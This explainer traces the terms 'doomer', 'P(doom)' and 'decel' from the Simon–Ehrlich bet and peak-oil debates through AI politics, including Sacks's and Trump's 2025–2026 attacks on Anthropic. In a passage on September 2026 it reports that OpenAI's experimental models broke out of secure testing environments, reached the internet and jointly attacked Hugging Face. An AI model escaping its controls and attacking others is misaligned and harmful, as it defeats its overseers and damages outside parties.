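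Simon was right that the metals would get cheaper, but he was partly lucky in the decade the bet covered. If it had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, applied the same bet to prices from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, they found that he would have won in 61.2% of 98 ten-year periods, with an average gain of 10.5%. But most of those periods overlap, so one long boom in metal prices can give Ehrlich many wins. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time.

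In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analyze the bet as a short sale, a trade that makes money when prices fall. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, because prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible losses had no limit.

The longer record supports Simon better than the bet does. Our World in Data found that the prices of the five metals had risen and fallen since 1900 with little overall change, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Growing demand has not made them much more expensive over that period, contrary to what Ehrlich expected.

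Donella Meadows reported another objection, that Ehrlich should not have bet on prices because they have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. Until then, on this view, governments, cartels and speculators move them. In the MIT team's model of chromium, the price stayed low and steady for decades and then rose steeply, so a ten-year bet could not have tested the model. But in 1972 the same team had cited a 500% rise in the price of mercury as a sign that shortages were beginning, and if a price rise is evidence of scarcity, a fall should count as evidence against it.

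### Comparing the scenarios with later data

Fifty years after the study, Herrington (2022) judged it "still prescient" in *The Limits to Growth model*. Her assessment was published by the Club of Rome, which had sponsored the study. This doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent checks.

A close match between the standard run and data from the years of growth does not show that a collapse will follow. In that run, population, food and industry all grow for decades before they fall, and an optimist in 1972 would also have predicted decades of growth. The model's runs differ most around and after the peak, which is also where the MIT team stopped trusting them.

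Two of the five quantities are hard to measure. World3 combines every metal and fuel into one "resource", and treats lead, mercury, asbestos, long-lasting pesticides and radioactive materials as one "pollution". Nobody publishes a world total for either, so a researcher has to choose a proxy, and a different proxy may make a different run fit best. The team also declined to give dates, so a critic could complain that the model is hard to disprove. That complaint has some force, but a forecast with vague timing has not necessarily failed.

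### One label for both

The press liked the contest between Ehrlich and Simon. Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis* reprints the opening of John Tierney's 1990 *New York Times Magazine* article about the bet, which called the two men "the Cassandra and the Dr. Pangloss of our era". Pangloss is Voltaire's foolish optimist. Cassandra, in Greek myth, was a prophet whose true prophecies nobody believed, so the name hardly suits Ehrlich, who lost the bet. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* says the article made Simon the hero and Ehrlich the villain.

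The historian Paul Sabin, whom Kestenbaum (2014) interviewed for NPR, wondered whether the bet had helped to reduce environmental debates to their extremes, with one side certain of catastrophe and the other that everything would be fine. The MIT team fit neither description, because they thought collapse was likely if nothing changed but avoidable if people acted.

Ehrlich's critics had good reason to discount his next forecast that named a date. To count his failures against the MIT team as well, they needed to show that both had made the same mistake. They could have made a reasonable case, since both underestimated how readily people find new supplies and substitutes. But the MIT team had tested that possibility by doubling the world's resources in its model, and in that run pollution, rather than resource depletion, ended growth. To challenge that result, a critic would have to look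 not at the price of tin but at how much pollution each unit of output causes, how quickly people can reduce it, and how long the damage takes to appear.

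## How "doomer" and "decel" entered the AI debate

"Doomer" came into use in the 2000s for people who believed predictions of doom, whereas "prophet of doom" usually means someone who makes them. Some of these people called themselves doomers.

### From peak oil to climate change

The early doomers worried about peak oil, the point when world oil production reaches its highest level and begins to fall. A blogger called "Doctor Doom" wrote "I became a doomer" in *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer*, published on Peak Oil Debunked in July 2006. A website had convinced him that it was too late for the world to switch to other fuels, and that billions of people would starve or die in wars over what remained. He soon distinguished fatalists, who had given up, from "powerdowners", who planned to wind industry down and looked forward to a farming society.

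By the time he wrote this, he had changed his mind. He called the movement a "doomsday cult" and accused the powerdowners of wanting to run the new society themselves. But he also gave four reasons for thinking the doomers wrong, all of which they could check. They assumed using less energy would be catastrophic, although Europeans used roughly half as much oil per person as Americans. They assumed only oil could do the jobs it then did. They counted the energy needed to build efficient cars as an extra burden, although factories were already using about as much to build wasteful ones. And they rejected each alternative because it could not replace oil alone, although several together might.

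Big Gav (2009), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, reposted an essay by Toby Hemenway, who admitted that people in the peak oil movement "chafe at the label of doomer" but thought many of them had an apocalyptic bent. When Hemenway suggested that peak oil might bring unemployment and hardship instead of collapse, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian", someone who believes supplies will never run short. He traced their certainty to a religious myth in which the world ends and is reborn. One reader objected that past failed prophecies could not stop oil production from peaking. That logic was sound, but the reader's main example was American oil production, supposedly in terminal decline since 1970, which later passed its old peak thanks to shale.

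In 2018 the word became a joke when users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, drew a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, and the commentary on his essay brought the word to a wider public. The climate scientist Michael Mann called a paper by Jem Bendell with a similar message "crypto-denialism", because he thought despair would lead to the same inaction as denial.

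In the climate debate, a doomer is usually someone who thinks it is too late to act, and people who want action use the word as a criticism. In the AI debate, the word is usually aimed at people who want action, many of whom are campaigning for new laws. Anyone who knows the word from climate change may wrongly assume that "AI doomers" have given up.

According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), AI doomers "went mainstream practically overnight" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The following spring, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced systems. Asking people for their P(doom) became almost common around Silicon Valley.

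### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that this probability is subjective. Someone with a P(doom) of 20% thinks there is a one in five chance that such a catastrophe will happen. The estimate is not a rate calculated from past cases, since there have been none, and it does not mean there is a 20% chance that catastrophe is inevitable.

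The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in an online comment from May 2009 by the programmer Tim Tyler, a skeptic. He wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated" and suggested that people who announce disaster want attention or want to play the hero. He also argued that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong. Others replied that nobody could be around to observe a world that had already ended, and that there were now plausible ways for the world to end.

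Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within 100 years. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the risk below 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, puts it above 95%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in 2024 that he put the risk above 50% on his own assessment of the arguments, but at 10 to 20% all things considered.

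Estimates of P(doom) vary partly because people mean different things by "doom." *Disambiguating Doom* lists several possible meanings, including the deaths of billions of people, human extinction, and the loss of much of the future's value even if people survive. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that building it would cause extinction, so either number could be called his P(doom).

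It also matters whether the estimate assumes that very capable AI will exist. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, arrived at about 20% in 2023. One of his inputs was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. If the catastrophe he had in mind requires such AI, then his estimate for a world that has it is

20% ÷ 50% = 40%.

Someone who quotes the 20% next to a colleague's 40% may therefore be reporting a disagreement that does not exist.

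In his January 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argued that the term had become a way for people worried about extinction to recognize each other and an easy target for everyone else. He expected a short insult such as "doomer" to beat any complicated argument about probability, and advised people to tell a general audience simply that AI is risky.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discusses Yudkowsky's alternative to asking for someone's P(doom), which is to ask what is the least that governments or companies would have to do to prevent extinction. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer. This question is harder to answer than giving a percentage, but the answer includes a remedy, which P(doom) leaves out. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may want to halt all development, while someone who puts it at 50% may see no policy that would help.

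### Who counts as a doomer

People in the AI debate use "doomer" in at least six ways.

| Meaning of "doomer" | Who falls under it |
|---|---|
| Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth preventing | Everyone who signed the 2023 statement in earnest, including the heads of three leading AI companies |
| Someone whose P(doom) is about 80% or more | Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, but not Hinton or Bengio |
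| A member of a particular circle of researchers associated with MIRI | Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger |
| Someone who has a high P(doom), expects AI to become dangerous before it has changed the world much, and expects it to be highly rational in pursuing goals | Many of the same researchers |
| Someone who thinks disaster is certain and not worth trying to prevent | Very few people in the AI debate |
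| Anyone gloomy about what AI will do, for example to artists' jobs | A large and varied group, including people who think talk of extinction is nonsense |

A person can be a doomer in the first sense while running a company that builds advanced AI. Hinton is not a doomer in the second sense, although he is among the best-known people to have warned about AI. A critic who does not say which sense he means can make the easier case against near-certainty and leave the audience thinking that he has answered someone who puts the risk at one in ten.

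Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, offered four names based only on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is: "fractionalists" for people below 2%, "wary" for about 2 to 20%, "alarmed" for about 20 to 80%, and "grim" for anyone higher. Most people could place themselves on this scale, but few have adopted the names.

Calling someone a "doomer" also confuses their estimate of the risk with their temperament. A person can expect a bad outcome and still be cheerful and hard-working, just as a doctor can give a patient poor odds without being gloomy. Conversely, a despondent person may think AI is harmless.

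### The dispute over the word

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum where many people worry about AI gave reasons not to say "doomer". The main one was that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks disaster is likely because of certain arguments can drop the belief when the arguments fail, but once she is a "doomer", changing her mind means leaving a group and perhaps disappointing her friends. The contributor admitted reacting with surprise when people gave an unexpected P(doom), their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, and regretted the pressure this put on them. The contributor also argued that the label leads outsiders to discuss the group's members instead of the evidence, and that it is "much easier to dismiss people than arguments."

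The contributor also objected that most of the people called doomers had not chosen the word, that others often used it to mock them, and that it sounded like "boomer", already an insult. The contributor also found the word unclear, having taken it to mean a P(doom) above roughly 80%, while an informal poll of a few people at a party produced several of the definitions in the table. The contributor suggested that "AI pessimist" might be better, or a longer description such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about", whose length could help by making it slightly more trouble to talk about people than about ideas.

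One critic replied that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, and that everyone else needed a name for them. The group used to call itself the "AI safety community", but Yudkowsky came to think that name now covered other work and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which hardly anyone adopted. The critic felt forced to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and chose the rude one, but offered to switch once the group agreed on something better.

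Others doubted that "AI pessimist" was a suitable term, because the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are very pessimistic about AI but scorn predictions of extinction. One participant blamed social media for the hostility and expected changing the vocabulary to make almost no difference. Another reported that staff at organizations concerned with AI risk in Berkeley, California, used "doomer" among themselves, often without meaning it as an insult.

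The critic was right that a group with a political program needs a name, and that its opponents should not have to invent a polite one. But "doomer" is also inaccurate, as the party poll showed. The people it covers may never agree on a name, because they have no membership list and disagree about both the risk and the remedy. When the subject is a policy, a critic can usually describe them by the policy they support. "People who want to pause AI development" is longer than "doomers", but readers will know who is in the group.

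### e/acc and "decel"

"Decel" comes from an online movement that calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), and wants technology, above all AI, to develop faster. Two of its founders, writing under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, explained its principles in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.

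The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* observes that e/acc was surer of what it opposed than of what it supported. In a March 2023 online conversation that included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Verdon similarly recalled that the founders began by "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and bonded over it (transcript in *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

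"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", an easy label for anyone outside the movement called accelerationism. Nobody seems to have established who used it first. In early 2024, a magazine reporter listed "decelerationists" among the usual names for AI pessimists in the San Francisco Bay Area, with "doomers" for the more panicky ones.

"Decel" implies that there are only two positions, faster and slower. It covers people who want to stop AI research altogether, people who want companies to test their models before release, and people who want both acceleration and deceleration, such as faster progress on medical AI and restrictions on AI that can design weapons.

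### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. He had a financial stake in the dispute because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

In the June essay he called people who feared AI names, but he also argued with them. He wrote that AI is not a living thing shaped by evolution and has no desires, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error. Those who fear AI reply that a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, even if it is not alive and has no desires. He also called people who expect AI to destroy jobs doomers, and accused them of the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work.

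The manifesto is mostly declarations. Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, and named as an enemy the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not do something until they know it is reasonably safe. He claimed the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* quotes other entries from his list of enemies, including "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, but he also attributed to his opponents a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death", a motive that only people can have.

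Most of the names on the list had been neutral or complimentary, in Bentham's terms. Banks, hospitals and airlines use "risk management" as the name for a routine part of their work. A reader who accepts it as the name of an enemy has already rejected the waterworks engineer's memo, regardless of its contents.

The tone was rougher online, where Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", in a comment reproduced in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. He was reacting to an advertisement for an expenses-paid month for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. Verdon called the same project evil and a form of psychological warfare. Viewers may reasonably want to know who pays for such videos, but neither man was discussing whether the dangers are real.

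### The fight over OpenAI's board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many accelerationists online treated the dismissal as a coup by decels. The word "decel" fit Emmett Shear, who replaced Altman for a few days, quite well, because he had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down. He has put his P(doom) at 5 to 50%.

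But Shear also said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. People who used the label were attributing a motive to the board before they had evidence of one. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Both words later spread to the White House and election campaigns.

### What accelerationists argued

Accelerationists made at least four arguments that do not depend on the name.

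In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea associated with the physicist Jeremy England. It holds that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that life began this way. The founders see intelligence and civilization as continuations of this process, and conclude that people should help it along. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic calls this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because nature does it. The critic reports that supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless. If that were true, decels could do no harm and nobody would need a movement to oppose them.

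Their argument about markets is more practical. A participant in the discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the two sides differed mainly on whether markets alone keep AI aligned, meaning that it does what people want. A company whose AI ignores its customers will lose them, so it has a reason to fix the problem. This incentive works well for faults that customers notice and can survive, less well for harm to people who never bought the product, and not at all for a disaster that kills all the customers. The same participant objected to "smears" that e/acc supporters would accept a murderous AI, and said Verdon did not expect one, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

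Accelerationists also argue that people have to build a new technology to learn how it will fail, because nobody can work this out in advance. The history of aviation and medicine largely supports them. Their opponents can accept this argument for every failure that leaves people able to try again.

The remaining argument, that delay costs lives, bears most directly on the charge of being a decel. If AI will cure diseases, people will die while they wait, and Andreessen has compared slowing it down to murder. Whether he is right depends on numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting advanced AI a year sooner would save 2 million lives, and that a year's delay would give researchers time to make it safer. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

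2 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 4,000.

Someone who sees a real risk of extinction may think a year of safety work could easily reduce it. Andreessen has given his P(doom) as zero. If he is right, a delay would bring losses without making anyone safer from extinction. He and his opponents would have to settle the size of the risk, and how much a delay would reduce it, before either could show that the other's policy would cause deaths.

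E/acc attracted some supporters more through its politics than through any one argument. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a self-described radical libertarian, welcomed e/acc as a revival of older hopes for biotechnology, mind uploading and settling space.

### How AI executives answer concerns

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) describes Andreessen's manifesto as an extreme case among essays by powerful people in AI. He collected 32 long texts published since 2017 by 19 executives and investors, and chose 14 of them, two each by the investors Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja and the chief executives Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

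He then went through the texts sentence by sentence and coded each response to a concern about AI. The table gives five of his ten codes, with invented examples from the waterworks.

| Code | Definition | What the manager might say |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Admits a risk | "A sensor could fail." |
| Refutation | Gives a counterargument | "The pump can't deliver a harmful dose." |
| Minimization | Treats the concern as minor, rare or exaggerated | "That hardly ever happens." |
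| Dismissal | Puts the concern down to ignorance or fear-mongering, without refuting it | "She doesn't understand software." |
| Deflection | Changes the subject, shifts blame or attacks the critic | "She just wants her night-shift pay." |

Calling someone a doomer could count as dismissal or deflection, depending on the rest of the sentence.

The writers most often responded to concerns by acknowledging them. In 13 of the 14 texts, however, the writer then justified or resolved the concern in a way that favored technology, often by proposing more of it. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he acknowledged no concerns and which was also the largest source of dismissal.

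Pérez-Urbina combined these codes with others for faith in technology, such as visions of a future utopia. He counted the coded sentences per 1,000 words, gave some codes double weight, and subtracted the total against technology from the total in favor. Dismissal and refutation both raise the score, dismissal by twice as much. A writer who soundly refutes a false alarm therefore scores as more uncritical of technology than one who ignores it, so the separate codes are more informative than the total.

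He found that opinions became more polarized after the release of ChatGPT and that five of the seven writers scored as more favorable to technology in their later text. Four of the five texts that did most to marginalize concerns also date from after the release. He suggests that the executives were reacting against the talk of safety that dominated early 2023. As evidence that they disagreed with it, he notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign an open letter that March calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But not signing the letter did not mean dismissing the danger, since three of those 18 (Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) soon signed the statement on extinction.

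The evidence for a change is also weaker than it appears. Ten of the 14 texts were written after ChatGPT came out, so a random choice of five would usually include three or four of them. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the release and one from after, and each man's two texts take very different positions. Pichai was slightly critical in 2020, when he argued for regulation, and strongly favorable in 2025, when he wrote about a "golden age of innovation". But they are only two people, and Pérez-Urbina himself warns that a writer may adapt to an occasion without changing his mind.

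The study is also small, and one person did the coding, so another reader might classify some sentences differently. It leaves out podcasts and social media posts, including remarks like the ones Andreessen and Verdon made about the video makers. Pérez-Urbina is open about his own position, calling himself "a concerned techno-optimist", but he also coined a loaded name, "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", for the beliefs he criticizes. He compares them to a contagion that can infect well-meaning people, much as Maddox called pessimism a syndrome. He did not measure how any of these responses affect readers, which he says would take surveys or experiments.

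## "Doomerism" and "hoax" in American politics, 2025 to 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was the most prominent person in the American government attacking "doomers" in 2025. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast about technology and politics. By September 2026 Trump himself was calling the danger from AI a hoax, and his allies had singled out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

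### Sacks's charges in 2025

Sacks set out his case at length in late May 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. Amodei had just warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within a few years. Sacks replied that nobody could know that half of white-collar jobs would disappear in two years, but his co-host had just described a weaker claim than that. His better argument was that most jobs combine many tasks, so AI can take over some of them without eliminating the job.

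Sacks's view on the danger of losing control of AI was more moderate than his language, and he came close to meeting the loosest definition of "doomer" himself. He accepted that AI might become a superintelligence beyond human control, said people should be concerned about it, and thought it very hard to put a percentage on the likelihood.

He then made three arguments that do not depend on the label. One was that American rules would slow only American companies in the race with China to build advanced AI. He put the chance that China would win at perhaps 30% and thought a loss of control much less likely. This is a serious objection to such rules, but it leaves out how bad each outcome would be. A small chance of human extinction could still matter more than a 30% chance of a Chinese lead.

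Another argument was that Anthropic had raised a false alarm before. Sacks said that the company had publicized an AI answer that supposedly could have helped a bioterrorist, that the scare led to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and that the answer turned out to be bogus. If he was right, people had reason to check Anthropic's next warning closely. But he also said that AI might one day help someone make a bioweapon, so his complaint was mainly about timing.

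He also thought the worst realistic outcome was a state that used AI to control its citizens, and he said the Biden administration's long AI rules would have favored two or three big companies without preventing any of the gravest dangers. Rules with those flaws are bad, but that can be a reason to write better ones as well as a reason to have none.

Sacks spent much of the program describing connections among AI safety funders, Anthropic and former Biden officials. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that has supported many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed its giving, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic. Several of Biden's AI officials had also gone to work at Anthropic. Sacks said he was explaining this because many Republicans did not realize where the ideas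 came from or who was funding them. He was also giving those listeners a reason to dismiss the next warning before they heard it.

That October Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, described AI in an essay as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he proposed that AI companies be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

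Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control over the officials who regulate it. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, so that smaller rivals would fail. Anyone could test part of this claim by checking whether the rules Anthropic has supported exempt small companies and working out what they would cost a company with ten employees. Even if the rules did favor Anthropic, Clark could still be right that AI is unpredictable.

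Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance's recent comments on AI. He complained of "inaccurate claims" about his company and mentioned meeting Trump that summer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) notes. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Because Sacks had attacked Anthropic's motives, its leaders spent part of their replies showing that they were not the administration's enemies, an issue unrelated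 to whether AI is dangerous.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind public distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with extinction from AI and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz. She called the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

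The concentration of funding deserves attention, since a hundred groups with the same donor are not independent of one another. But the total that Sacks called "propaganda money" covers work to study or reduce the danger as well as publicity. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy had paid for technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed people's minds. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways, including what people can safely tell a pollster, that the gap is very weak evidence of the donors' influence.

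Open Philanthropy responded that AI had enormous potential and also posed unprecedented risks, and said leaders of both parties shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, argued that if the donors had bought public opinion, one would expect the public to repeat their message. Instead, he said, most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. He added that the wealth of some people who take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

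The charge continued into 2026. In July, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (Decker, 2026) blamed Anthropic's lobbying for heavy-handed government restrictions. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and have a reputation for long lines. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

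### Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He feared that the big AI companies were racing to build something with a good chance of killing everyone within a few years. According to *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026), he had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, or at most a few months, and did not specify how it would kill everyone.

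Both points are fair, but neither refutes Coxon. His short stay limits how much he could have learned from the inside, and a warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen gives critics little to check.

Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that stores code. The incident was far from lethal, but it showed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could escape their makers' controls, which is one step in most accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. In May 2025 Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts, had said that people should not be so afraid of what was then "an exceptionally good autocomplete". He acknowledged that the technology might improve a great deal, and it had clearly done so sixteen months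 later.

On September 12 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said much the same, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After years of competing, they had a practical reason to call for restraint together, since a company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it.

### The "Hoax Buster"

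In Ireland that Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. On Monday, September 14, he posted six times on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots "marching into our Cities". He called it wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, called opponents of the technology traitors, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

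The marching robots made the warning easier to laugh at. Amodei had asked companies to slow down, and the recent incidents involved software, not robots, breaking into other companies' computers.

Trump also argued that the United States could not afford to lose the race with China and that AI and data centers were a historic engine of growth. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he claimed President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. The day before, China's minister of state security had published a warning that AI endangered the country's security. That doesn't mean China would agree to slow down, but Trump could ask Xi about it the following week, when Xi was due at the White House.

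Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question to expose a trick, but it better supports the other side, because a company has no obvious commercial motive to ask for rules that might ruin it, and people usually give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. The question also conflicts with Sacks's theory that regulation would make Anthropic richer by crushing its rivals.

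Later that day Trump telephoned the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the podcast's hosts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the call on stage during an interview. Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump told thousands of technology executives and investors over speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang above all, but also much of the audience, stood to lose money if AI development slowed.

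### "Orchestrated"

Conservative commentators had begun calling the alarm a plot before Trump did. On September 11, *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) described the "orchestrated launch" of a panic against AI. Around the same time, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). On September 16, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

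Evidence such as messages or payments could support this charge. But proof of planning would not establish a hoax, because someone who resigns in protest may well plan the announcement with friends and still be sincere. Coxon's resignation also could not have started the alarm, because people had been worrying about OpenAI's escaped models since the company reported them weeks earlier.

The charge had changed since 2023. "Doomer" had mostly meant a gloomy outsider such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose critics said he was pessimistic by temperament. Trump and Sacks were now using "doomer" or "hoax" against the heads of the companies that build AI. Critics could not easily say that these men did not understand AI or were too timid to build it, so they accused them of bad faith.

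The accusers disagreed about the motive:

| Accuser | What the warners supposedly wanted |
|---|---|
| Palihapitiya, May 2025 | Money from investors, since Anthropic's warnings tended to come when it was raising funds |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Rules that only Anthropic could easily follow |
| Sacks and his co-hosts, September 2026 | To influence the election and hold off competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run |
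| Strom, September 2026 | Regulation, less competition and government bailouts |
| Trump, September 2026 | To sabotage the country and his legacy |
| Tenbarge, September 2026 | Publicity for the industry and influence over regulation |

Strom (2026) made his case in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, published on a conservative website. Tenbarge, who writes a feminist newsletter, otherwise has little in common with Trump. She thinks talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and distracts people from pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. She at least explains why a company would say its own product might kill people.

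The events of September do not fit the publicity theory well. The alarm made stocks fall, and the quarrel with the White House worried investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Still, a company can misjudge its own publicity, and people can have mixed motives, as Sacks himself had pointed out in 2025. When Palihapitiya wondered whether Anthropic's leaders believed in the danger only while raising money, Sacks said he thought they believed it all the time, though they might time their press releases. On that view the warning was not a hoax, though it could still be self-serving, exaggerated or wrong.

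### The effective altruism memo

In the week of September 21, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a political adviser to Trump had written it from outside the government. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo mentions shrimp because some effective altruists worry about whether shrimp can suffer.

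The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement and calls their connections "the Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to effective altruist causes before going to prison for fraud. Curi and Caputo note that the memo does not directly tie the abortion and veganism material to Amodei.

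This is the "suspicious connections" attack that Bentham listed two centuries earlier. Some of the connections are real, including the marriage Sacks described. The claim about Amodei's founding role is more doubtful, since the usual account credits two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. None of these connections changes the fact that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

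Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism before the memo appeared. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has said he is not a member. The family and funding ties cast some doubt on these answers. Anthropic's leaders also concede more than they need to, because denying the association lets their critics treat it as relevant to whether AI is safe.

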